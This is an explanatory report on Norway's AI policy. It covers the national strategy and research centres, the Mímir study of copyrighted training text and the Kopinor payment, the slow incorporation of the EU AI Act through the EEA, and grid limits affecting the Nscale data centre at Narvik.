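# Norway's AI policy: the national strategy, the EU AI Act and the Narvik data centre

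## What the Norwegian state has funded and aimed for since 2020

Norway is outside the European Union (EU), which its voters declined to join in 1972 and 1994. It has belonged to the EU's single market since 1994 through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which also covers Iceland and Liechtenstein. Goods, services, capital and workers move under common rules in this market, and the three countries adopt the EU laws that govern it without a vote on them. An EU law takes effect in Norway only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement and Norway writes it into national law. Artificial intelligence (AI) falls partly under such rules, including the EU's AI Act of 2024. Norway decides for itself what to spend on research, which language models to build and how fast public bodies should adopt them.

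The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, established in January 2024, leads this work. Karianne Tung of the Labour Party was its first minister and still held the post on 10 August 2026. Torgeir Micaelsen, also of Labour, had succeeded her by 2 October, when *Ny avtale om KI på jobb* (Skipperø, 2026) reported on the signing of a national agreement on AI at work.

Several state bodies have roles relevant to AI. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) guides the public sector's use of technology. The Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) is to coordinate supervision under the AI Act, and the Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) enforces privacy law. Digdir works with both in KI-Norge (AI Norway), the national body for AI guidance and testing. The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) advises parliament and government on new technology. Statnett operates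 the national electricity grid, and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs the sovereign wealth fund.

### The 2020 strategy and the research billion

In January 2020 the Conservative-led government of Erna Solberg published *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, the national AI strategy. Ministers picked out health, the sea, energy, mobility and public administration as fields where Norway already had strong firms or good data. Much of the document covers the conditions for AI, such as access to public data, text collections in Norwegian and Sami, computing power and skills.

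The government adopted seven principles for responsible AI from an EU expert group. AI systems should leave humans in control, be safe and robust, protect privacy, be explainable, treat people equally, benefit society and the environment, and have someone accountable for them. The principles were not themselves legally binding, though privacy and discrimination law already covered some of them.

The state kept several of the strategy's practical promises. Datatilsynet opened a regulatory sandbox, in which it helps selected projects work out how privacy law applies before they launch. Digdir set up a resource centre for data sharing, and Norway joined the EU's Digital Europe funding programme. Progress on the larger ambition, to lead in AI that respects individual rights, is hard to measure. The strategy did not include a spending total.

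In September 2023, the Labour-led government of Jonas Gahr Støre announced at least NOK 1 billion for AI research over five years. The Research Council of Norway, the main state funder of research, held a competition and in 2025 chose six national centres. They include MishMash (AI and creativity) and TRUST (trustworthy AI) at the University of Oslo, AI LEARN (learning) at the University of Bergen, SURE-AI (sustainable and risk-averse AI) at the research institute Simula, and a centre on AI for decisions at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim.

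An equal split of the billion would give each centre about NOK 167 million, or about NOK 33 million a year. This average shows the scale of the funding, not any centre's actual grant. It is enough for a good research group but far less than a frontier model costs. The billion also doesn't show how much research funding has grown, since a government can reach such a sum partly by moving money within the Research Council's budget.

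### Norwegian-language models and the Mímir experiment

Language models learn from very large amounts of text, and most text on the internet is English. Norwegian has few speakers and two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. NorwAI and the National Library have done much of the work on Norwegian models. NorwAI, a research centre at NTNU, began in 2020 with Research Council funding and industrial partners. In 2024 it released open models, some of which it built by training foreign models further on Norwegian text. The National Library has the better archive. Publishers must deposit their works there, and it has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country.

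Much of that archive is under copyright. In late 2023, organisations of publishers and other rights holders wrote to the government with concerns about this use of their material and demanded payment for it. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library for evidence, and the library formed a project called Mímir with the University of Oslo and NTNU. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a Norwegian model improves when it is trained on protected text.

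They assembled two collections. The "base" collection held 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, public documents, computer code and works free of copyright restrictions. The "extended" collection held 82 billion words. It included everything in the base collection, 18 billion words from protected books, 9 billion from protected newspapers, and more web text and code. The extra web text and code complicate the comparison, because they made up about a third of the added words and did not come from publishers.

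The team then trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Four were core models, two trained from scratch and two built on the finished weights of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. In each pair, one model was trained on each collection. The team made nine more models by training the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each time on a particular kind of protected text. The last four were the core models after extra training on nearly 5,000 written instructions. The programme took 270,000 GPU-hours.

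The team ran each model through 28 tests covering nine skills, including reading comprehension, world knowledge, summarisation, translation and command of Norwegian. It kept each model's best result across several prompts, rescaled the results to 0–100 and added up the nine skill scores.

| Training | Total score | Change from base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, from scratch | 414.0 | – |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |
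| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Base, then books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then nonfiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Extended, from scratch | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Mistral 7B, unaltered | 448.0 | +8.2% |
| Mistral 7B, then base | 480.3 | +16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, then extended | 483.0 | +16.7% |

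Most of the gain from copyright-protected text came from newspapers. The model trained with newspapers gained about 31 points in command of Norwegian (commas, grammar, idioms) and in translation, but lost about 5 across the other seven skills together. Fiction lowered the total score, although it made the model's prose more varied. Translated books also did harm, according to the scores of De la Rosa and colleagues, who nevertheless call fiction the only harmful addition.

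These differences need some caution because none of the 17 models was trained for another 10,000 steps on base text alone, which makes the effects of extra training and new text hard to separate. Adding up the scores for nine different skills also gives each skill the same weight, for no particular reason.

The last two rows of the table matter most for policy. When training began from Mistral's weights, the extended collection beat the base collection by 0.6 per cent, and the team was unsure whether this difference was statistically significant. After instruction training, the gap shrank to half a point out of more than 500. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model already trained on an enormous amount of text may gain little from more text of any kind, or Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar material.

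### Paying for the text

After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the terms under which the library held certain newspapers, and the team could not release the base models as planned. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained replacement models that performed equally well, and released those.

On 19 December 2025, the library reached a formal agreement with Kopinor, the organisation that licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), the library pays NOK 45 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to train models on newspaper text. The agreement excludes pictures, magazines and the trade press. The library may give the finished models away under a set licence, but it may not pass on the text collection or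 train models that specialise in delivering news. Publishers can withdraw their material, but only from later training. Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before 2028, but either may cancel at once if essential conditions for it change, or if the other commits a serious breach and fails to put it right. Ending the agreement would not affect models that the library has already trained and released.

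The library presented the first models under this agreement, Borealis 2.0, in August 2026. They cover Bokmål and Nynorsk. The government's assignment also includes the Sami languages, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. By November the compensation was ready to be paid to newspapers, the publishers' association MBL announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026).

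Kopinor and the library have also finished negotiating an agreement on books, but the government's budget proposal for 2027, presented on 7 October, contained money only for a second year of newspapers. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to culture minister Lubna Jaffery, the heads of Kopinor and two book-trade organisations accused the government of stopping its own project halfway. They argued that books supply what newspapers lack: long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and literary language.

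Mímir gives that argument only weak support. Adding all books to newspapers produced a lower total than newspapers alone, and adding only nonfiction barely changed it. But the experiment could hardly have detected the benefit the letter describes. The models handled text in stretches of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), a few pages at most, and de la Rosa and colleagues themselves wanted new tests for creative writing and understanding plots.

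The newspaper payment has a similar problem. Borealis starts from foreign weights, and Mímir found almost no gain from protected text in models built that way. A different starting model and newer articles could change that result. The payment also buys a legal right to use the text, which the tests did not measure. It costs NOK 45 million a year, more than a fifth of the research billion's yearly average.

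### Build or adopt

Those foreign weights come from Google's open Gemma models, which the library trains further on Norwegian text, according to *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026). Nygård-Hansen also reports that the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, told the launch audience that the library had no chance otherwise. People disagree about whether a small country should settle for building on a foreign model.

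Writing for the Language Council of Norway, Teigland (2026) argues in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always coincide with national ones. NHO, the country's largest employers' federation, and a group of leading firms raise a similar concern in their *Intensjonserklæring*, which describes the concentration of critical technology in a few countries and a few very large companies as a growing strategic risk. They propose a more selective response than Teigland, seeking leading positions in industrial AI in fields such as energy and defence, where Norwegian firms already have the expertise.

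The case for adopting foreign models rests mostly on quality for money, and the best evidence comes from Mímir. Without further training, Mistral 7B, trained mainly on English, outscored both models the Norwegian team had trained from scratch. It was far worse at summarising and at Norwegian grammar, but further training corrected most of these weaknesses. A country that starts from an existing foreign model benefits from the money already spent on it and can spend its own on text, testing and use.

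Borealis is a compromise between the two positions. It is built on an American model, but according to Nygård-Hansen, Norway controls the Norwegian training data, the adaptation and where Borealis runs. A small version works on an ordinary laptop, so hospitals and municipalities can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

Google cannot switch off a copy of its model that is already on a Norwegian server, but if the large developers stopped releasing open models, Borealis would become outdated and Norway would have nothing newer to build on. Training a model from scratch would protect against that. Mímir's figures suggest the result would be a worse model for now, and training it would also need much more computing power, which is one reason the plans for a data centre at Narvik drew political interest. Joint Nordic training, as Teigland proposes, would at least share the cost among several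 countries.

### Is fast adoption the right target?

The state has set clearer goals for using AI than for building it. In the national digitalisation strategy of September 2024, the government aimed for 80 per cent of public bodies to use AI by 2025 and all of them by 2030. Its plan for 2025–2029 moved the 80 per cent target to 2026.

The target is based on the number of organisations that use AI. A directorate that has rebuilt its casework around AI counts the same as one where a few employees summarise documents with a chatbot, and neither has to show that anything improved. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how much work AI does in the public sector, or how well.

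There is still a decent argument for the figure. It appears in a passage about cutting bureaucracy and easing staffing, where the cabinet also promised fewer and clearer goals and less detailed control from above. A crude number fits that approach because it pushes the slowest agencies to start but lets them choose how. Agencies also learn things from using AI that they cannot learn from planning, and an agency that waits for certainty will end up buying systems it cannot judge.

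The opposing view is that moving fast puts the steps in the wrong order. *KI-assistenter i arbeidslivet*, a practical guide to AI assistants by the government-appointed Ekspertgruppen for ansvarlig innføring og bruk av KI-assistenter, begins with questions for an employer to settle: is the purpose clear, is the organisation ready, does the law permit the use, is the technical set-up in place, and does anyone control quality afterwards? In *Kunstig intelligens og medbestemmelse*, slides for defence employees in the civil service union NTL, Frivold (2026) adds the total cost of running the tools safely and asks which areas should not use AI at all.

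A public body could answer all these questions, rule AI out of its sensitive casework and still meet the target by using a single tool elsewhere. The two positions conflict only if a deadline makes managers skip the questions, and some evidence suggests they skip at least one. *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life* (Bevanger, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, a federation of unions for graduates, in which one in four respondents said that union representatives had no part in introducing AI at their workplace. However, the survey also covers private employers and records what employees perceive.

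On 2 October 2026 the government signed an agreement on workplace AI, mainly about employee participation, with eight national organisations: the union federations LO, Unio, Akademikerne and YS, and the employers' organisations NHO, KS, Virke and Spekter. Bevanger notes that it is the first national agreement of its kind in the Nordic countries; unions in Sweden, Denmark and Finland rely on existing law and on agreements for single sectors or companies. Under the agreement, employers are to introduce AI in line with the Working Environment Act and existing consultation rules. Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026) lists the areas of cooperation: productivity, skills, preventing exclusion and worse working conditions, and sharing experience. The agreement runs to the end of 2029. A coordination group of the signatories, state agencies and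 research institutions will follow it up, with the digitalisation ministry in charge.

Håbrekke (2026) reports in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg* that Micaelsen wants organisations to adopt the technology "quickly and safely" while involving their employees. In the same article, Stian Bragtvedt, who studies algorithmic management at the research institute Nordlandsforskning, says that AI will succeed in the workplace only if employees have both influence and competence. If he is right, consulting employees helps adoption succeed, even if it takes time.

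The agreement gives unions a stronger claim to be consulted but few new ways to enforce that claim. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* describes the agreement as a letter of intent. When Håbrekke asked how it would protect the occupations most exposed to AI, LO's deputy leader Henriette Jevnaker said it was too early to say which concrete measures the parties would agree on.

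## Bringing the EU AI Act into Norwegian law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is due to bring Norway stronger rules on AI at work and in many other areas. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and has applied parts of it since February 2025, but none of it is law in Norway yet.

### The route through the EEA

A regulation of this kind reaches Norwegian law in five steps:

1. The EU adopts the regulation.
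2. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein negotiate adaptations with the EU. These are short texts that fit the regulation to countries outside the union.
3. The EEA Joint Committee, in which both sides sit, adds the regulation to the EEA Agreement.
4. The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, consents. Norway needs this consent when a regulation requires new legislation or affects the budget, and the AI Act does both.
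5. The Storting passes a Norwegian act that gives the regulation legal force.

The AI Act is at step 2. In June 2026 it was still outside the EEA Agreement, according to europalov.no, a website that tracks EU law for Norwegian readers. In August Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, said that progress depended partly on the negotiations over adaptations. The government has started drafting the Norwegian act so that step 5 can follow quickly.

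A ministry memo from December 2024, reproduced in europalov.no's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, sets out what the negotiators have to settle, including who holds power over companies. The Act gives the European Commission sole authority to supervise the makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In the EEA, however, the EFTA Surveillance Authority normally does the Commission's job for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The negotiators must therefore decide which body could demand documents from a model developer in Oslo or fine it.

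The other problem is scope, because the EEA Agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation, border control or foreign and security policy. The ministry concluded that the Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure probably fall outside the agreement, though it planned to check whether Norway's membership of the Schengen passport-free area means that some of them apply anyway. Norway may not change the text beyond the agreed adaptations.

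### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do.

| Risk level | Examples | Main requirement | Applies in the EU from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulating vulnerable people, reading employees' emotions | Banned, with some exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High, by area of use | Hiring, education, critical infrastructure | Risk management, good training data, documentation, human oversight, a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
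| High, as part of a regulated product | Medical devices, lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Games, spelling checkers | Nothing specific | – |

Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including documenting their models and respecting copyright. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

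The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that it adopted on 8 July 2026 and that took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. That was six days before the first deadline. The Commission's proposal included the later dates as outer limits, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. News coverage after the adoption also gave August 2028 as the end of the phase-in. The Omnibus eased the duties of smaller organisations but also added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE.

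### KI-loven and its delay

The planned Norwegian act, KI-loven, would make the AI Act Norwegian law. In March 2025 the government expected KI-loven to take effect in late summer 2026. In the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), Tung said that Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU".

The ministry sent out a draft law for comment from 30 June to 30 September 2025 and received close to 150 responses, many of them favourable. In *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the national human rights institution (NIM) welcomed the incorporation of the EU AI Act. In *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the welfare agency (Nav) supported most of the draft and approved of its open powers to issue detailed regulations later, once authorities have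 seen how the Act works.

The expected bill did not appear in late summer 2026. In Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), Tung set out a new plan, under which the government would consult on the Omnibus changes in the autumn and aimed to present a bill in spring 2027. Teige (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government opened the consultation on 30 October. Torgeir Micaelsen, Tung's successor, argues that the changes give businesses simpler requirements and more room to test products. Teige also found a less flattering explanation in the ministry's consultation paper: technical standards, guidance and national supervision were all taking longer than expected.

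Even if the bill arrives on time, the Storting still has to debate it, and the Omnibus has to be incorporated separately into the EEA Agreement. Because the EU delayed the high-risk duties, a Norwegian law passed in 2027 could take effect before they begin in the EU. Without the delay, Norway would already be four months behind on them. Norway is 22 months behind on the Act's bans, and that gap is growing.

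### What binds a maker of hiring software

A hypothetical small company in Bergen makes software that ranks job applicants using their CVs and recorded video interviews. In December 2026, it sells only to Norwegian employers.

The AI Act places no duties on this company, but Norwegian privacy law does, because Norway adopted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018. If the company handles applicants' data on behalf of employers, it must keep the data secure and follow the employers' instructions. Most of the other duties fall on the employers, who need a legal ground for using the data, must tell applicants how they use it, and may let software alone make a hiring decision only in narrow circumstances. Employers must also obey the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act, which forbids discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program sorts the applicants. The company has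 no specific duty to test its ranking for bias before selling it.

If the company wins a customer in Sweden, two of the AI Act's rules apply at once, because the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the seller is based. The software may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, because the ban on emotion recognition at work also covers recruitment, with exceptions only for medical and safety purposes. If a chatbot conducts part of the interview, the company must design it so that applicants learn they are talking to a machine.

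The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system on the list is not high-risk if it barely affects decisions, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling. The company will therefore need a risk management system, suitable training data, technical documentation and a design that lets a human understand and override the ranking. It must also assess its own compliance and put a CE mark on the product. The Swedish employer will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system. The Omnibus also allowed a grace period for this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

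Until the EEA negotiations bring the Act into the EEA Agreement, the EU can treat a Norwegian company as a supplier from a third country, like one from Japan or Brazil. Such suppliers must appoint a representative inside the EU before they sell a high-risk system there.

### Who will supervise

The Act relies mostly on existing authorities. For example, a medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. Each country also needs one authority to coordinate the others and deal with the EU. In 2024 the ministry asked the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ) which authority should take this role in Norway.

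DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) compares four candidates and finds none of them ideal. A new body would be expensive and slow to build and would struggle to recruit, and nobody yet knew how much work it would have. Datatilsynet had expertise in supervision but not in product safety, and DFØ doubted that companies would see it as impartial because it defends privacy so firmly. Digdir had expertise in AI but runs digital services for the whole state, so it might have ended up supervising itself. Denmark gave the job to its digitalisation agency despite a similar conflict of interest.

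Nkom was the remaining candidate. It had about 170 employees and long experience of checking that radio and network equipment meets European product rules, which is close to what the AI Act demands. But DFØ noted that Nkom had little contact with the organisations that use AI, especially municipalities, that it was taking on responsibility for data centres at the same time, and that recruiting specialists to its head office in the small southern town of Lillesand might take time. DFØ still recommended Nkom, with a review after three to five years, and the government followed the advice in March 2025.

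As coordinator, Nkom will represent Norway in EU bodies, help less experienced regulators carry out inspections, and advise companies and the public. It will also inspect systems that no other authority oversees. DFØ did not work out which authority should oversee each high-risk area, including hiring.

Some high-risk products need approval from an independent testing body before they go on sale. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, judges whether those testing bodies are competent. Hiring software doesn't need this approval because its makers assess it themselves.

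In *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), the equality ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) welcomes the law as a major advance that could help uncover biased AI, but criticises its heavy use of self-certification and doubts that the supervision is strong enough. DFØ's forecast gives the ombud some support, because it expected little inspection and a lot of guidance in the first years, as happened when the GDPR arrived in 2018. For hiring software, that would mean a self-assessment before sale and, in those first years, probably little checking afterwards.

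Independence is another weak point. When DFØ wrote, Nkom took instructions from the ministry in everything except market regulation, and the ministry also heard appeals against Nkom's decisions. In its consultation response, the Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) wants both the supervisor and the appeals body to be independent. Independence matters most when the supervisor inspects public agencies, because the government is pressing them to adopt AI quickly.

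### Two sandboxes

Norwegian authorities have more experience guiding AI projects than inspecting them. Datatilsynet's sandbox accepted its first four projects from 25 applicants in 2021 and has since completed more than a dozen. Organisations apply in rounds, and Datatilsynet looks for projects that could benefit the public and raise legal questions others will also face. Its staff work with each project for some months and then publish a report. Participating projects are not exempt from the law and do not receive official approval.

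One of the first four came from Nav. When an employee is on long-term sick leave, Nav must hold a meeting with the employee and the employer within 26 weeks, unless it is clearly unnecessary. Nav's advisers have to decide well before then whether a meeting is needed, so they have to guess how long the absence will last. Nav believed that it called too many people to pointless meetings. It wanted a model that would use data about earlier cases to predict how long each person would be absent, and leave the decision to the adviser.

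The project concluded that Nav could probably use such a prediction lawfully to support an adviser's decision, because the law already gives Nav the task of deciding on these meetings. Whether Nav could lawfully train the model was much more doubtful. Training required personal data about a very large number of people whose sick leave had ended and who would not benefit, and the statutes did not clearly permit that. The sandbox could not solve this problem, because only the Storting could pass a clearer law. The AI Act won't solve it either, since an agency that trains a model on personal data still needs a legal ground under privacy law.

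KI-Norge's sandbox is meant to go beyond privacy law and cover the AI Act. Companies are supposed to be able to develop and train systems there, and the government expects start-ups and other small firms to gain most. Under the Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith are exempt from its fines, though they remain liable for damage to others. This exemption matters little in Norway until KI-loven takes effect, because Norway has no AI Act fines before then.

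Tung launched KI-Norge in June 2026, according to Digi.no. Whether its sandbox has admitted any projects is unclear.

### Enough, too little or too much?

The government wants exactly the same rules as the EU. As in the hiring example, a company that sells in both Norway and Sweden would then face one set of requirements and lose its third-country status. Cecilie Myrseth, the trade and industry minister, said in 2025 that common rules would make it easier for Norwegian companies to compete. On the delay, Tung told the news agency NTB, in a report published by Digi.no, that Norway was well equipped because its existing laws are technology-neutral. The privacy rules, the penal code and the copyright act already apply to AI.

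This is largely right about the high-risk duties, which nobody in the EU has to meet yet either, but less so about the parts of the Act already in force there. A Norwegian who talks to a customer service chatbot has no right under the AI Act to be told that it is a machine. In October 2026, *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) still described the ban on reading employees' emotions as on its way to Norway. Privacy law makes most such monitoring hard to justify, but without the ban, an employer can still argue for it.

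On 5 October 2026 the government announced that it wanted a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent national rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). This suggests that the government itself sees a gap in technology-neutral law. Adopting the AI Act on time would not have closed that gap, because the Act has no general ban on such glasses.

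Datatilsynet wants Norway to go further by adopting the whole Act, including the parts that the EEA Agreement doesn't cover, and adding a national ban on remote biometric identification. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. The argument for full adoption is strong because AI errors can do some of their worst damage in policing, prosecution and border control, where people may lose their freedom. If Norway adopted only what the EEA Agreement requires, a company screening job applicants could face stricter AI rules than the police.

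The case for the biometric ban is less clear. The Act bans only real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing terrorism. Countries may set stricter rules, and Forbrukerrådet wants Norway to adopt a general ban, especially on commercial use. A shop would already struggle to find a legal ground under the GDPR for scanning its customers' faces, so for businesses a ban would mostly make the law clearer and easier to enforce. It would change more for the police, who would lose a tool that the EU permits in emergencies. Whether they should lose it depends on how far one trusts the exceptions to stay narrow.

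Critics in industry worry instead that heavy regulation will drive AI companies out of Norway. Documentation and risk management cost a company with ten employees proportionally far more than Google, and the Norwegian market is small. Firms also had good reason to complain that they were told to prepare for duties whose technical standards did not exist. The EU effectively conceded that point when it passed the Omnibus.

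The warning that companies will leave Norway because of the Act is open to doubt, since moving wouldn't help them much. A company that relocates to Stockholm comes directly under the Act, and one that relocates to San Francisco is still bound when it sells to Europeans. Only a company willing to give up the European market could avoid it. No Norwegian company is known to have moved because of the Act, though that proves little so far because KI-loven is not in force. The industry is not united behind the warning either. *Høringssvar* (2025), from the technology association TEK Norge, supported the draft's aim of combining responsible use with innovation and competitiveness.

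The critics have a stronger argument about companies that never start, or that avoid high-risk products such as hiring tools. These losses would be hard to see, and a count of departing companies would not include them. The ministry expects few systems to fall into the high-risk group, which would limit the damage.

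## The Narvik data centre and the dispute over electricity

The AI Act covers AI systems but has few rules for the data centres they run in. Norway does not have enough electricity and grid capacity for all the companies that want to build data centres there. The best-known case is a large AI data centre near Narvik, a port in the far north.

### What the companies announced

OpenAI, Nscale and Aker presented the project as Stargate Norway on 31 July 2025. It is named after the Stargate data centre programme of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out computing power, would design and build the site. Aker, an industrial investment company controlled by its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke, would own half of it in a joint venture with Nscale.

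Nscale (2025) described plans for a 230-megawatt (MW) data centre at Kvandal, just outside Narvik, with an ambition to add 290 MW. The target was 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. The partners promised to use only renewable power and to offer the waste heat to businesses in the region.

Nscale and Aker committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW. At least $250 million of that would be equity, split equally between the two companies. Later phases depended on signing customers. At the same cost per megawatt, the full 230 MW would cost about $11.5 billion, though the companies gave no such figure.

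OpenAI committed itself to even less. Its *Introducing Stargate Norway* says the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a buyer of computing capacity, with an option to take more later. This is an expression of interest from which OpenAI could withdraw.

### From OpenAI to Microsoft

Seven weeks later, on 17 September, Aker (2025) announced that Microsoft had signed a binding five-year agreement worth about $6.2 billion, with deliveries in stages from 2026. OpenAI had not signed a binding contract. The joint venture deal formally closed on 13 October, and in its announcement that day, Aker (2025) still listed the OpenAI project alongside the Microsoft contract.

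In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the Narvik joint venture for shares in Nscale, which was raising about $2 billion from investors at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Aker also invested $350 million in cash in the company. Aker (2026) expected to end up with 27.3 per cent of Nscale's share capital, or 23.9 per cent after counting shares that Nscale may have to issue later. This would make Aker the largest shareholder in Nscale. Nscale would own the Narvik company outright, so Norwegian ownership of the site would fall from half to an indirect minority stake.

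On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had enlarged its order. Narvik is to receive more than 30,000 additional GPUs from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation in 2027.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had no agreement with Nscale, and OpenAI said it would get computing power in Norway through Microsoft. Some Norwegian reports still called OpenAI a customer in September 2026, probably because they relied on the 2025 announcements, which attached OpenAI's name to the project. These reports were partly right, because if Microsoft rents the chips from Nscale and OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, OpenAI's models can run in Narvik even though OpenAI owes Nscale nothing. But Microsoft is the customer that matters for the project's profitability, because it has signed a contract.

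### Building, financing and waste heat

By November the site had been renamed Nscale Narvik and was still under construction, according to *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026). The deadline for the 100,000 chips was then six weeks away. Aker did not repeat that target when it announced the first Microsoft contract, nor did Nscale when it announced the second. It is unclear how many chips are running.

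The number of chips is a poor measure of progress. The original plan allowed 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else in the building. Newer chips do more work but also draw more power, so fewer fit within 230 MW.

The $2 billion that Nscale raised in 2026 is for the whole company, which is building in several countries, and Aker did not specify a share for Narvik. Aker said in 2025 that income from the Microsoft contract would help pay for construction, so a delay in delivering the chips could delay some of the money for the remaining construction.

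The project has come into conflict with the energy regulator, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE), over its waste heat. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which is usually not hot enough for heavy industry but can be used in greenhouses, fish farms or district heating. NVE threatened fines over a missing analysis of how Narvik's heat could be used. The analysis was due on 15 November 2026, and it is unclear whether Nscale met the deadline. Offering the heat costs the company little, but the analysis would show whether anyone near Kvandal wants it and would pay for the pipes.

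### How much electricity is that?

The Narvik data centre would use about 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year if it drew 230 MW continuously. That is about 1.3 per cent of the roughly 155 TWh Norway produces in a typical year. The centre's actual use would be somewhat lower, since no data centre runs at full load all year.

The grid also has to meet peak demand, which comes in the coldest hour of the winter. Norway's record demand is just over 25,000 MW, and the Narvik data centre's 230 MW equals 0.9 per cent of it.

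The Narvik data centre alone would hardly strain the national power system, but many other projects also need electricity. *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports Statnett's totals for all data centres in Norway. The table compares them with Nscale's plans, which include a site of about one gigawatt (1,000 MW) at Hemnes, farther south in the same county.

| | Capacity (MW) | Use in a year at full load (TWh) | Share of record demand |
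| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narvik, as planned | 230 | 2.0 | 0.9% |
| Narvik, with the hoped-for expansion | 520 | 4.6 | 2.1% |
| Hemnes | about 1,000 | 8.8 | 4% |
| All data centres in operation | 800 | 7.0 | 3.2% |
| Reserved for data centres not yet built | 4,200 | 36.8 | 17% |
| Formal applications in the queue | 9,100 | 79.7 | 36% |
| Informal requests | 18,000 | 157.7 | 72% |

Meeting the informal requests alone would take about as much electricity as the whole country produces. An informal request does not commit a developer to anything, so this total is not a forecast.

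Even the reserved capacity probably overstates what is coming soon. Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026) reports that Statnett projected data centres in the entire Nordic region would use 28 TWh a year by 2030, up from 8 TWh in 2024. Norway's existing centres and reservations alone would use about 44 TWh a year at full load, so Statnett must have expected many of the projects with reservations to be unbuilt or partly idle in 2030. But it has to keep reserved capacity free for whoever holds it, so projects that exist only as plans can keep viable ones from getting power.

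### The pause

On 9 November 2026 Statnett stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centres. The pause is to last until 1 August 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). It also halts new applications for approval of a facility's technical functions and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt lines, the main lines of the grid.

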